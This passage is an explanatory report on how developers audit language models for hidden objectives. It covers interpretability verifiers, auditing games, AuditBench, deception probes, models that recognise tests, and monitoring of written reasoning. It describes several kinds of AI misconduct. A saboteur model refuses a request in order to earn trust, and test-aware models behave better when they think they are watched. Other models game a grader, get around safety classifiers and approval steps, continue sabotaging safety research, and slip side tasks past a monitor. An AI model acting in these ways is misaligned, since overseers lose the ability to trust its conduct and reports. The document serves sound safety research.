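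Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scales should show why. Their first method also tests only whether a part of the network would be sufficient by itself, so many different parts of a network with backup mechanisms will pass. They suggest a stricter rule that an explanation must account for every part of the network and justify whatever it leaves out.

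More importantly for safety, XOR has only four inputs, apart from the small random noise that the researchers sometimes added. All 45,543 explanations agree on all four, so there are almost no untested inputs on which one explanation could predict the network's behaviour better than another. In a large network, rival explanations might agree on every test but disagree about an untested input, and a developer could then choose the most reassuring one.

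### Proofs that accept any explanation

One reply is that an inspector may not need the true explanation. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, built a verifier that takes a network and a proposed explanation and calculates a guaranteed accuracy. It uses the explanation to construct an idealised network, then calculates how far that network scores the right answer above the others and how much the real network could differ from it. If the idealised network scores the right answer 5 points above any other and the real network can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right.

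A false explanation produces an idealised network that differs greatly from the real one, so the guaranteed accuracy is low. The guaranteed accuracy never exceeds the true accuracy, because the verifier doesn't assume that any of the explanation is true. If two developers offer incompatible explanations, one guaranteeing 90% accuracy and the other 95%, both guarantees are valid and the inspector can use the higher one.

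Wu and colleagues used the verifier to settle a disagreement between two earlier teams about how certain networks combine shuffles. Given two rearrangements of five objects, these networks output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either team's explanation. With their own explanation, which combines elements of both, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time that brute force took. Brute force only has to check 14,400 pairs of shuffles, so the result is more useful for judging explanations than for saving time.

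This reply works for the evidential claim but not for the constitutive claim, which requires that there be a fact about which inner workings a network has. Méloux and colleagues' results make it harder to assume that such a fact exists.

It also depends on having a proof. Without one, people have to compare explanations in other ways. Méloux and colleagues say one option is to accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

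Another option is to rank explanations by their virtues, as philosophers of science do with theories. The physicist David Deutsch holds that a good explanation is hard to vary, because changing any detail would spoil it. The Greek myth that winter comes because Persephone has gone to the underworld fails this test, since a story about a different goddess would explain winter just as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a much harder explanation to vary, and it also implies that Australia has summer when Europe has winter. By Deutsch's standard, "the head gives more weight to larger numbers" is a good explanation, because replacing "larger" with "smaller" would ruin the proof. The thousands of readings of the XOR network are poor ones, because many of their steps can be swapped for others without loss.

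Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), treats compact proofs as a way to measure some of these virtues. A tighter guarantee indicates a more accurate explanation, and a shorter proof indicates a simpler one. But accuracy and simplicity can conflict, as they did for the networks that pick the largest number, and there is no formula for how much accuracy to give up for a shorter proof. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that anyone should reject a completely different account of a network just because it uses one more unit.

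A regulator who wanted explanations could avoid this dispute by asking for a guarantee that an independent verifier has checked, and accepting whatever explanation produced it. Nobody can yet supply such a guarantee for language models, so the regulator would have to judge the explanation directly. The developer would probably have chosen that explanation from several that fitted the tests.

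## Audits of a model with a hidden objective

Nobody can yet prove much about a whole language model, but evaluators could still assess how well its developers understand it. Evan Hubinger proposed this in 2023. Under his proposal, evaluators would examine the developers' reasons for expecting good behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

Hubinger was concerned about a model with a hidden objective, a goal that shapes its behaviour but that it does not reveal in ordinary use. Such a model could give testers the answers they hoped for. He thought that finding deception in a finished model might be harder than preventing it during training, because the tester has to outwit a capable model. He feared that if regulators made behavioural tests the standard, companies would pass them and have little reason to work on prevention.

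He wanted to keep behavioural tests but also require understanding, more strictly as models become more capable. He expected the public to find this reasonable because he believed other industries do not normally release powerful systems that nobody understands. Medicine is a large exception, with lithium as one example.

### What a model can do and what it would do

Hubinger distinguishes two kinds of evaluation. A capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something if it tried, such as copy itself onto other computers. An alignment evaluation tests whether it would try, for example whether it would ever talk people out of shutting it down.

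A model could fail a capability test on purpose. A good countermeasure is to fine-tune the model (train it further) on the task itself. For example, testers with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biological weapons could train the model on a random 500 and test it on the rest. Training pushes the weights towards correct answers whatever the model's goals are, so a model that knows the subject will probably show it. To prevent this, the model would have to control how training changes its own weights, which Hubinger expects to remain very hard until models are well beyond human ability. The method is weaker if nobody can supply correct answers and testers can only reward success, because a model that never attempts the dangerous task gives them nothing to reward.

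Fine-tuning does not help with alignment in the same way. If testers train a model to talk people out of a shutdown, they learn that it can do so, but not whether it would have without the training. A model that hides its objective and behaves well already scores well, so further training on good behaviour creates no pressure to change that objective. The testers can only observe the model, which may work out that it is being observed.

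Hubinger borrows an extreme example from Paul Christiano. A model might behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The model could quickly check whether two numbers multiply to give RSA-2048, but no tester could produce them. It would be like Program B, the water-heater controller with one dangerous input, except that testers could not try the input even if they knew what the trigger was. The model would have to wait a very long time, perhaps forever, before it misbehaved. A model that would not wait that long would need an earlier sign of real use, and one commenter questioned whether recognising a test has to be easier than disguising one.

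In 2023, Hubinger thought capability tests were mostly enough for the models of the day, because those models could not cause a catastrophe even if they tried. He wanted tests of understanding for later models but admitted that nobody knew how to measure it.

Hubinger also saw that a badly designed test of understanding would repeat the weakness of behavioural tests. The explanation "it returns the smaller of the request and 60" correctly predicts Program B's output on 999,999 of its million inputs. An evaluator who scored explanations by average accuracy would give this one 99.9999%, even though it is wrong about the only input that matters. Hubinger therefore wants the test to depend on the worst case, not on an average over a narrow range of inputs. He suggests that evaluators could at least use the model's entire training data as the range, but is not sure this would be enough.

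He considered building on the auditing game, an existing method in which one team plants a problem in a model and other teams try to find it.

### A game with four teams

Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in 2025 at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Four teams of people investigated a language model without knowing its hidden objective, which involved the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. Reward models have biases, which means they give high scores to some features of an answer that people don't want. According to *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism*, Marks and colleagues trained their model to exploit such biases and conceal that it was doing so.

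Anthropic later repeated the three stages of training on a publicly available model. It first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models, presented like the model's original training data. It then trained the model to act on the biases and not to disclose them. This second model also pursued its objective in situations unlike those in its training, and automated attempts to make it reveal the objective failed.

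*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of the four teams found the original model's objective. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites the game as a success for white-box evidence, because the teams with interpretability tools did much better than the team without access to the training data. But the team that failed had access to neither the model's internals nor its training data, so we can't tell from its failure which of them it needed.

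Access to the training data and access to the model's internals provide different evidence. If the training data include documents that describe the biases, an investigator can learn about the objective by searching the data. This is evidence about the model's history, but it doesn't explain how the network computes its answers. Searching the data would help less with an objective that emerged by accident during training and that no document describes. Internal analysis might find such an objective, but researchers can't test this with a game in which the data describe the objective. A cleaner experiment would give some teams only the internals and others only the data.

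### Audits by AI agents

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers have therefore built AI agents (language models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) and had them play the same game repeatedly.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and it tended to stick to an early idea. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were both important to these successes. Anthropic cautions that the figures may be too favourable because it had used the same game to develop the agent.

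In an example from Anthropic, its agent found evidence in a model's internals suggesting that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then confirmed this by asking the model ordinary questions, which did not require knowing how the network produced the recommendations.

Another game relied almost entirely on behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with five versions of a Claude model. Three were trained to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and two were harmless. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with the models, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly, putting the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur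 and below 50% for each harmless model.

Random guessing would classify all five models correctly only once in 32 attempts, so the result is encouraging, though five models is a very small sample. The saboteurs were also easy targets, because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing. Even so, the agent identified only one of the three in its own report. It nearly always noted the sabotage in its summaries of individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it averaged over thousands of conversations, many of which contained other odd behaviour. The researcher caught the remaining two by reading the most suspicious conversations himself.

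In one conversation, an employee who lacked the authority ordered a saboteur model to release another AI model outside the company. The saboteur correctly refused, but its written reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and the possibility that the request was a test, in which case refusing might earn it trust and more freedom later. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it in the model's favour. The auditor could learn the reason without examining the network's internals because the model had written it down, but a model that had learned to conceal its goal might not write it down.

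### Black-box and white-box tools compared

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to find out which tools help an auditor most. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, a publicly available model, one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some copies flatter every user, some favour Russia's interests when they discuss policy, and some give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents saying that the model behaves that way. They then trained each copy not to confess its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. These combinations produced 56 models.

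The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It tried each tool 16 times on every model and could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt counted as a success if any of those guesses was right.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The three tools that helped most were all black-box. One gives the model plain text to continue, without the usual chat format (58.0% success). Another has the model write the user's next message instead of its own (53.2%), and a third forces the model to begin its answer with chosen words (51.6%). For all three, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same tools were no better than chat, partly because the agent often ignored them. In two thirds of the attempts that offered text continuation, the agent never used it.

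The white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features with readable descriptions, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. When the training against confession was stronger, the agent did three or four percentage points worse with white-box tools than with chat alone. One tool altered the activations to make the model more honest, but the success rate fell to 22.3% because the model often confessed to faults it didn't have and the agent investigated them.

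A single behaviour shows more clearly what the tools can do. One model was sceptical about regulating AI only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. The following results are for a version that had learned this from documents and had the weaker training against confessing it.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Kind | Successes in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | black-box | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | white-box | 8 |
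| Activation oracle | white-box | 14 |
| Chosen opening words, with helper | black-box | 15 |
| Text continuation, with helper | black-box | 15 |

The sparse autoencoder revealed features about AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias became obvious. This information from inside the model was useful, but the agent could make at least as much progress without it.

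The best black-box tools work partly by recovering the training data, so they may be much less effective against an objective that did not come from such data. Text continuation worked best on models that had learned from documents, reaching 86.6% for those with the weaker training against confession. This is probably because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to write more of the same when given a document to continue. Similarly, when the models that praised Anthropic's researchers were asked to write a user's message, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the models treated people from different companies. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.

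For models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, success averaged only 22.2% across the tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. AuditBench is therefore poor evidence for relying on white-box tools, but it doesn't show that black-box tools are adequate.

The comparison also depends on the agent. One model cheated at programming problems by writing in the expected answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder pointed to features about the format of programming competitions, a good clue that a better investigator might have followed up, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap between what a tool reveals and what an agent does with it may narrow as agents improve.

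Other comparisons are mixed. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an agent that compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that could only ask questions. They also cite a game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The researchers who ran the game recommended training a model on the tested task to remove any such underperformance, much as Hubinger would advise. But attempts to draw out hidden ability sometimes raised honest models' scores too, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was underperforming deliberately. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that looks for differences in how two models behave, and cites 2026 research in which black-box methods were competitive at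 this task. Such an agent doesn't need a list of bad behaviours to look for, but it can't detect a fault that both models share.

### Probes that detect deception

Researchers build a deception probe by recording a model's activations while it gives some answers they know are honest and others they know are deceptive, then fitting the probe to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

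Seth and Sankarapu report an experiment in which linear probes distinguished honest answers from strategically deceptive ones in realistic scenarios where a model had something to conceal. The AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999. When set to wrongly flag 1% of honest answers, the probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones.

These are excellent scores, but their practical value depends on how common deception is. Suppose a company uses such a probe on a million answers, of which 100 are deceptive. The probe will flag between 95 and 99 of those, along with about 10,000 honest answers, so fewer than one in 100 flagged answers will be deceptive. The company couldn't learn much from the total number of flags either. If every answer were honest, it would expect about 10,000 flags, and that total would typically vary by about 100 in either direction by chance. The deceptive answers add slightly less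 than that. Somebody would have to read the flagged answers and recognise the lies, as the auditor of the Claude saboteurs had to do by hand.

The researchers also knew which answers were deceptive. Johnston and colleagues found that a kind of probe that works on one sort of bad behaviour can fail on another. A model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 may answer every question honestly today, so a detector of deceptive answers would have nothing to flag.

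Probes can still reveal things that outputs do not. Seth and Sankarapu describe research on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Probes showed that a model's internal tendency to refuse a request dropped sharply partway through its reasoning, before it began its answer. The answer alone would not show that the model had come close to refusing.

### Nanda's argument against relying on interpretability

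Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he had been won over by probes, which he called "a really simple, really boring technique". He is much less hopeful that interpretability can certify a model as free of deception.

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, because a clever enough deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but will find it much harder to fake the computations behind its words. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that this reasoning holds behavioural tests and interpretability to different standards. It is right about the weaknesses of behavioural tests but leaves out equally deep weaknesses in interpretability. Networks represent more concepts than they have units, so the concepts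 overlap, and the tools researchers use to separate them introduce errors. This would be a problem even if no model tried to hide its thoughts.

Researchers can find evidence of deception inside a model, but it is far harder to show that there is none, because they might have missed it. Nanda asks how much of the model they would need to understand to be sure, whether 90%, 99% or 99.99%. One commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it, so they would not need to prove that the original contained none. Another commenter objected that existing explanations account for at most 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model that they cover. A further reply was that the part people think they understand might carry extra information, for instance in the exact strength of each feature.

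Nanda takes "highly reliable" to mean roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doubts that either approach can offer this for AI systems far more capable than people, and recommends combining many imperfect methods. Several of his suggestions are behavioural. Testers can ask many copies of a model the same questions and look for inconsistencies, edit a model's written reasoning so that it seems to have concluded it is not being tested, or set traps that tempt it to reveal its intentions.

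In his view, interpretability is useful in such a combination because it may fail in different cases. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models and internal tests miss 50%. If the misses are independent, 10% of deceptive models will pass both. But if the internal tests miss every model that the behavioural tests miss, 20% will still pass both. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth for models that deliberately conceal their aims.

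One commenter on Nanda's essay argued that black-box methods probably look better in research than they would in practice. Researchers who plant a behaviour spend little effort on how the model presents itself, whereas companies intensively train the models they release to come across as friendly. A released model's words might therefore reveal less than a research model's, and its internals might be the better guide. This is plausible, but AuditBench gives it only limited support, because stronger training against confession made the white-box tools less useful too. Another commenter doubted that internal evidence alone would convince other people that a model was deceptive. If so, a regulator would have difficulty defending a decision to block a model on that evidence.

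Nanda says that a change in how developers build models, or large numbers of AI systems doing interpretability research, could overturn his forecast. His team has still acted on the argument. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's move from trying to understand models completely to working on safety problems where it can measure progress with today's models. Barez and colleagues, who are more optimistic about the field, also say it is unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

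### From planted objectives to unknown ones

When researchers plant an objective in a model, they know what an auditor should find, so they can count how often the auditor misses it. They can't do this for a released model. They can also discover that a method doesn't work, as Treutlein and colleagues did when the automated report missed two saboteurs that had made no attempt to hide.

A successful audit is harder to generalize to other models. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internals. An objective that developed gradually over ordinary training might be spread more widely and leave no such trace. Auditors in a game may also know there is something to find, and afterwards they learn whether they found it. In AuditBench, an auditor succeeds if one of ten guesses is correct, but an auditor of a real model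 would have ten suspicions and would not be told which, if any, was correct. Even the harmless models in the sabotage game raised some suspicions that a real audit would have had to follow up.

Auditors who succeeded needed a lead and a way to confirm it. The lead could come from the training data, an internal feature or a strange piece of text, and they could usually confirm it by watching what the model did. Neither step required an explanation of the network. To rule out a hidden objective, an auditor would need a reason to think nothing was left to find, and neither the black-box nor the white-box tools provided one.

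A clean audit is still evidence, but its strength depends on how closely a real hidden objective would resemble the planted ones. Suppose an auditor who never accuses an innocent model initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a hidden objective. If the audit would find such an objective 86.6% of the time, as text continuation did for the models it suited best, a clean result lowers that chance to about 3%. If it would find one only 22.2% of the time, the average for the hardest models in AuditBench, the chance falls only to about 16%. To choose between these figures, the auditor would have to know how a real hidden objective forms and how well a model would conceal it, both of which researchers decide when they plant an objective.

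## Release assessments of models that recognise tests

Companies also have to decide whether to release models in which nobody planted an objective, and many of these models can tell when someone is testing them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the company's tests of the model, gives an example. In one simulation, the model found that a machine was about to dispense a prescription for ten times the normal dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, with no pharmacist on duty. In its written reasoning, the model called this "a classic agentic safety test" and considered what the "correct" behaviour would be. It concluded that it should alert someone but not intervene itself. That may well be the right decision, but it doesn't show what the model would have done if it had believed the patient was real.

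Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether the model mentions it or only its activations reveal it. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real. If it recognises 99% of tests, a tester who runs 1,000 of them should expect about one case of misconduct and has a 37% chance of seeing none. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 clean tests would rule out misconduct rates above about 0.3%. But only about ten of those tests would have shown how the model behaves when it takes a situation to be real, and in real use it would misbehave about 10% of the time.

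Recognising a test is harmless if the model would have behaved the same way anyway. Testers therefore need to know how often a model recognises tests and whether doing so changes its behaviour.

### Stated and unstated recognition

The simplest measure is how often a model mentions that it may be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured this in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and also asked the model directly whether conversations were tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 4.6 (February 2026) includes the results.

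| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being tested | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks the test out of two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 was better at recognising tests than the older models but mentioned them less often, so anyone who counted only mentions would have concluded that it recognised tests less often.

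How often a model mentions being tested also depends on the test. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, received its first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. It found no serious misconduct, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little from its tests. Better experiments would have taken a long time, so Apollo gave no formal assessment and said its work should not count for or against the model.

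The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, predicted that later Opus models would get better at recognising tests and mention it less. The first half of the prediction has held up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, reports that AISI gave several models pairs of conversations, one from real use and one an artificial reproduction. Opus 4.7 told them apart 72% of the time, Mythos Preview 84%, Opus 4.8 86%, Mythos 5 88% and Opus 5 95%. (AISI had improved its questions since February, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table.)

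Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned the possibility of a test significantly more often than earlier models, but that Opus 5 did so less often, and did not know why. In AISI's main test, Opus 5 did so 9.8% of the time, which AISI attributes mainly to the test's more realistic scenarios. AISI still would not assume that Opus 5's good behaviour in the tests was representative, because a model may be able to recognise a test and act on that without mentioning it.

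### Readings from inside the model

Anthropic used an activation oracle, a type of tool that AuditBench also tested, to check whether Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. The test scenario, chosen partly because it was contrived, gave the model a chance to blackmail someone. The researchers picked 50 random tokens from each response, had the oracle describe the model's activations at each one, and counted the model as aware in that response if any description mentioned a test. By this measure, the model very often recognised the test, even in responses that did not mention one.

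This way of counting can exaggerate how often the model recognises a test. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test for 2% of tokens, it would do so at least once in about 64% of responses. The method is therefore better for comparing conditions than for estimating that rate.

*An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, by Yalvaçer, describes a similar search for unspoken recognition in Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to a limited group. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used three measures and checked whether they agreed. The first was a set of probes, which scored 300 tokens of each response for patterns linked to testing or monitoring. The second used a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into short descriptions. Anthropic ran it on the same 300 tokens and calculated the share of descriptions that mentioned a test. For the third, Anthropic asked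 the model afterwards how likely it was, from 0 to 1, that the conversation had been artificial.

All three measures gave higher scores to tests than to real use, and higher scores to suspicious scenarios than to innocuous ones. But the measures correlated only weakly across the test conversations. They differed most on tests built from real sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The probes gave these tests about the same scores as real use, while the other two measures rated them much more artificial. Anthropic suggests that the measures may capture different kinds of awareness, or that some may be noisy or flawed. A developer using only the probes could have concluded that these tests were as realistic as real use.

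More realistic tests may not solve the problem either, because some situations are suspicious in themselves. In one scenario, a user tries to get the model to buy weapons-grade nuclear material. The model's conduct in this test may be a fair guide to its conduct in use if it would also treat a real request of this kind as a likely test. Otherwise, the test is misleading. Anthropic can't tell which is the case, because it has no reliable source of real conversations with comparable stakes.

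For Opus 5, Anthropic ran the autoencoder mostly on responses that other monitoring had flagged, and mainly on an early version of the model. In one expense-auditing task, the model noticed that two rules charged the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap, but its final answer gave the doubled total without the note. The descriptions of its activations included "the grader likely won't care", although the task didn't mention a grader.

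### The steering experiment

These readings can't show whether recognising a test changes what a model does, so Anthropic suppresses the recognition, which it calls steering, and runs the behavioural tests again.

The researchers first find a direction in the activations that is linked to testing. For Opus 4.6, they wrote pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described an AI being tested through a simulated conversation, and the second described an AI having a conversation. They subtracted the second prompt's activations from the first's, and the full list of differences is the direction. For example, if three of the activations were 5, 2 and 7 for the first prompt and 1, 2 and 6 for the second, the differences would be 4, 0 and 1.

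They then subtract a small multiple of this direction from the activations at every layer while the model runs, which moves the activations away from the pattern linked to testing. For Opus 4.6, they used a strength of 0.1, where 1 is the average size of the activations in the middle layer. This was roughly the highest strength at which the model still wrote normally.

The researchers suppress the direction and repeat their tests. The main test is an automated audit, in which other AI models stage situations for the model and score its conduct. The researchers also run the audit while suppressing control directions, made in the same way from irrelevant pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Almost any interference could make a model behave worse, so the result is evidence about recognising tests only if the effect is clearly larger than that of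 the controls.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on several later models. Suppression increased deception more in Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, according to allthings.how, a website that summarised the Opus 4.7 card.

| Model | Change in misconduct when Anthropic suppressed recognition |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | One of four directions caused a moderate increase, to a level above the normal rates for Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but below that for Sonnet 4.5. The other directions and the controls had much smaller effects. |
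| Opus 4.7 | Deception increased more than in earlier models. |
| Mythos 5 | One of three directions caused a significant increase. The effects of the controls were comparable or smaller. |

Control sentences about a train in some cases affected misconduct about as much as the direction being studied, which weakens the Mythos 5 result. The direction also significantly reduced mentions of being tested, which is stronger evidence because the controls did not do so consistently.

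Comparing the models is also difficult. The direction that had the largest effect on Opus 4.6, from the pair about testing and conversation, had no effect on Mythos 5 beyond the noise in the controls. But Anthropic used a strength of only 0.01 on Mythos 5, a tenth of the earlier setting. Mythos 5 may depend less on recognising tests, or the strength may have been too low.

Even the stronger push did not fully suppress recognition. In the blackmail scenario, it nearly eliminated Opus 4.6's written mentions of testing, but the activation oracle still detected recognition in a fairly high share of responses. When suppression is incomplete, a small rise in misconduct can reflect a much higher rate in situations the model takes to be real. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and misbehaves in 10% of the rest, so testers see misconduct in 1% of tests. If suppression lowers recognition to 60%,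 they will see it in 4%, a rise of only three percentage points. The testers could calculate the 10% from that rise if they knew how much recognition had fallen, but that requires a trustworthy measure of recognition, and the three measures for Mythos 5 barely agree.

### Suspicion of tests and suspicion of misuse

Anthropic offers two interpretations of the Opus 4.6 result. One is that the model behaves better when it recognises a test, so it may help with misuse more often in real use than in tests. The other is that wondering whether a request is a test is part of how the model recognises misuse. A request for nuclear material is suspicious whether it comes from a tester or a criminal. If suppression removes this suspicion altogether, the model will behave worse in the experiment than in real use.

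The details somewhat support the second interpretation. The largest increases were in cooperation with users' misuse and with harmful instructions from developers, where suspicion of a request helps. In separate scenarios that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, frame someone for a crime or sabotage research, misconduct stayed near zero. But the model still often recognised the blackmail scenario after suppression, so its good conduct there is weaker evidence than it seems.

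The Mythos 5 results, by contrast, indicate that suppression did not stop the model from noticing misuse. The largest increases were in accepting claims of authority that the model could not verify and in bypassing steps that needed a person's approval. In the conversations that changed most, the model often identified the problem in its reasoning but went ahead anyway. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test may do more to make the model act on its concerns than to make it notice them. This possibility is more worrying for a release decision, because in ordinary use the model might notice a danger and ignore it.

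Another explanation is that the direction also represents something else. Anthropic cites Aranguri and Bloom, who found that suppressing the direction from the pair about testing and conversation may make a model friendlier and more conversational. Anthropic's own experiments supported this. A friendlier model might agree to more requests whether or not it suspects a test.

To help separate these explanations, researchers could suppress the direction while the model handles harmful requests that it already treats as real. If the model still became more cooperative, the loss of its ability to recognise a test could not explain the change. For the most serious requests, however, researchers would need real high-stakes conversations, which Anthropic lacks.

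### Criticism of the Opus 4.8 assessment

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, published on 28 May, concludes that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the card, quotes it as rating the risk from misalignment "very low", though higher than for models before Mythos Preview.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* questions whether the tests measure what Anthropic uses them to measure, which psychologists call construct validity. It raises three concerns. Monitoring a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness. And the AI models that score the tests come largely from the same family as the model under test, so they may agree because they share assumptions. The paper claims only that some of Anthropic's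 conclusions are more confident than its methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

The first concern is correct but limited, and it is the reason for examining activations at all. The second is consistent with Anthropic's difficulty in measuring awareness. *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Anthropic found more mentions of testing in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview, while Petri, its publicly available audit tool, indicated the opposite.

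The third resembles Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs. Mythos 5 staged the audit conversations that Anthropic used to measure Mythos 5's awareness, and it later judged Opus 5. If models of one family overlook the same kind of misconduct, adding another judge from that family will not reveal it. Outside testing and using other companies' models both help. When Anthropic compared Opus 4.6 with competitors, it averaged the scores of three judges, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

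### The decisions to release

Anthropic released all these models in some form. It released Opus 4.6 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections in its safety policy, although Apollo had given no assessment and suppressing the model's recognition of tests had increased misconduct. According to allthings.how, Anthropic said the deception result for Opus 4.7 needed more work and released the model before fully resolving the matter.

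Mythos 5 went only to a small number of trusted partners, while the public received Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards. But the reason for the restriction was the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity, not its recognition of tests. Anthropic gave four reasons for remaining fairly confident that it could detect major problems in Mythos 5:

- Some of the most worrying scenarios concern work inside Anthropic, for which it has plenty of realistic data.
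- Earlier models had behaved in use broadly as the tests predicted.
- Suppressing recognition changed behaviour only to a limited extent.
- Real situations as strange as the most extreme tests might also make the model suspect a test. Anthropic calls this reason more speculative.

The record of earlier models is probably the best of these, because it includes real use. Anthropic thought it unlikely, though possible, that this agreement between tests and use would break down between models as apparently similar as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. But AISI later gave both models partial records of work in which a model was already undermining safety research, and checked whether they would continue. Mythos Preview actively continued 1.7% of the time, and Mythos 5 13.6% of the time. This weakens the argument from similarity, though it doesn't show that Mythos 5's tests were a poor guide to its use.

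Opus 5 continued the sabotage in two of 1,482 attempts. This would rule out a rate above about 0.4% with 95% confidence if the attempts were a random sample of real opportunities, but they were not, and Opus 5 could tell AISI's tests from real use when asked. Anthropic rated the model's overall alignment risk as very low.

Evidence also came from real work. When employees used Opus 5, monitoring caught the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely trying to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of responses. In every case it was trying to complete the user's task. This evidence mostly avoids the problem of models recognising tests, but monitoring counts only the misconduct it detects, and ordinary work may offer few opportunities for the most serious kinds.

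### Monitoring written reasoning

Much of this monitoring depends on the reasoning models write before they answer, as did the sabotage audit in which a model wrote down its secret goal. In September 2026, OpenAI said the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. Anthropic had found the reasoning of Mythos 5 denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon. It did not clearly see this change in Opus 5's training records, though its automated judge flagged more hard-to-follow reasoning in Opus 5 than in Opus 4.8.

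Readable reasoning can also leave things out. In one test of sabotage ability, Anthropic told models to carry out a harmful side task during ordinary work without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, compared with 26% for Opus 4.6. When Opus 4.6 wrote out its reasoning, it completed the side task undetected in 18% of attempts. The model was acting on instructions, so the test doesn't show that it hides its aims by choice.

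A model might also encode information in its choice of words or punctuation. To check for this, Anthropic trained two copies of Opus 4.6's base model on 11,000 mathematics solutions. One copy learned from the original reasoning and the other from paraphrases, which would have erased most hidden codes. The two copies performed about equally well, so on mathematics the useful information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the text. The result is weaker evidence about other subjects.

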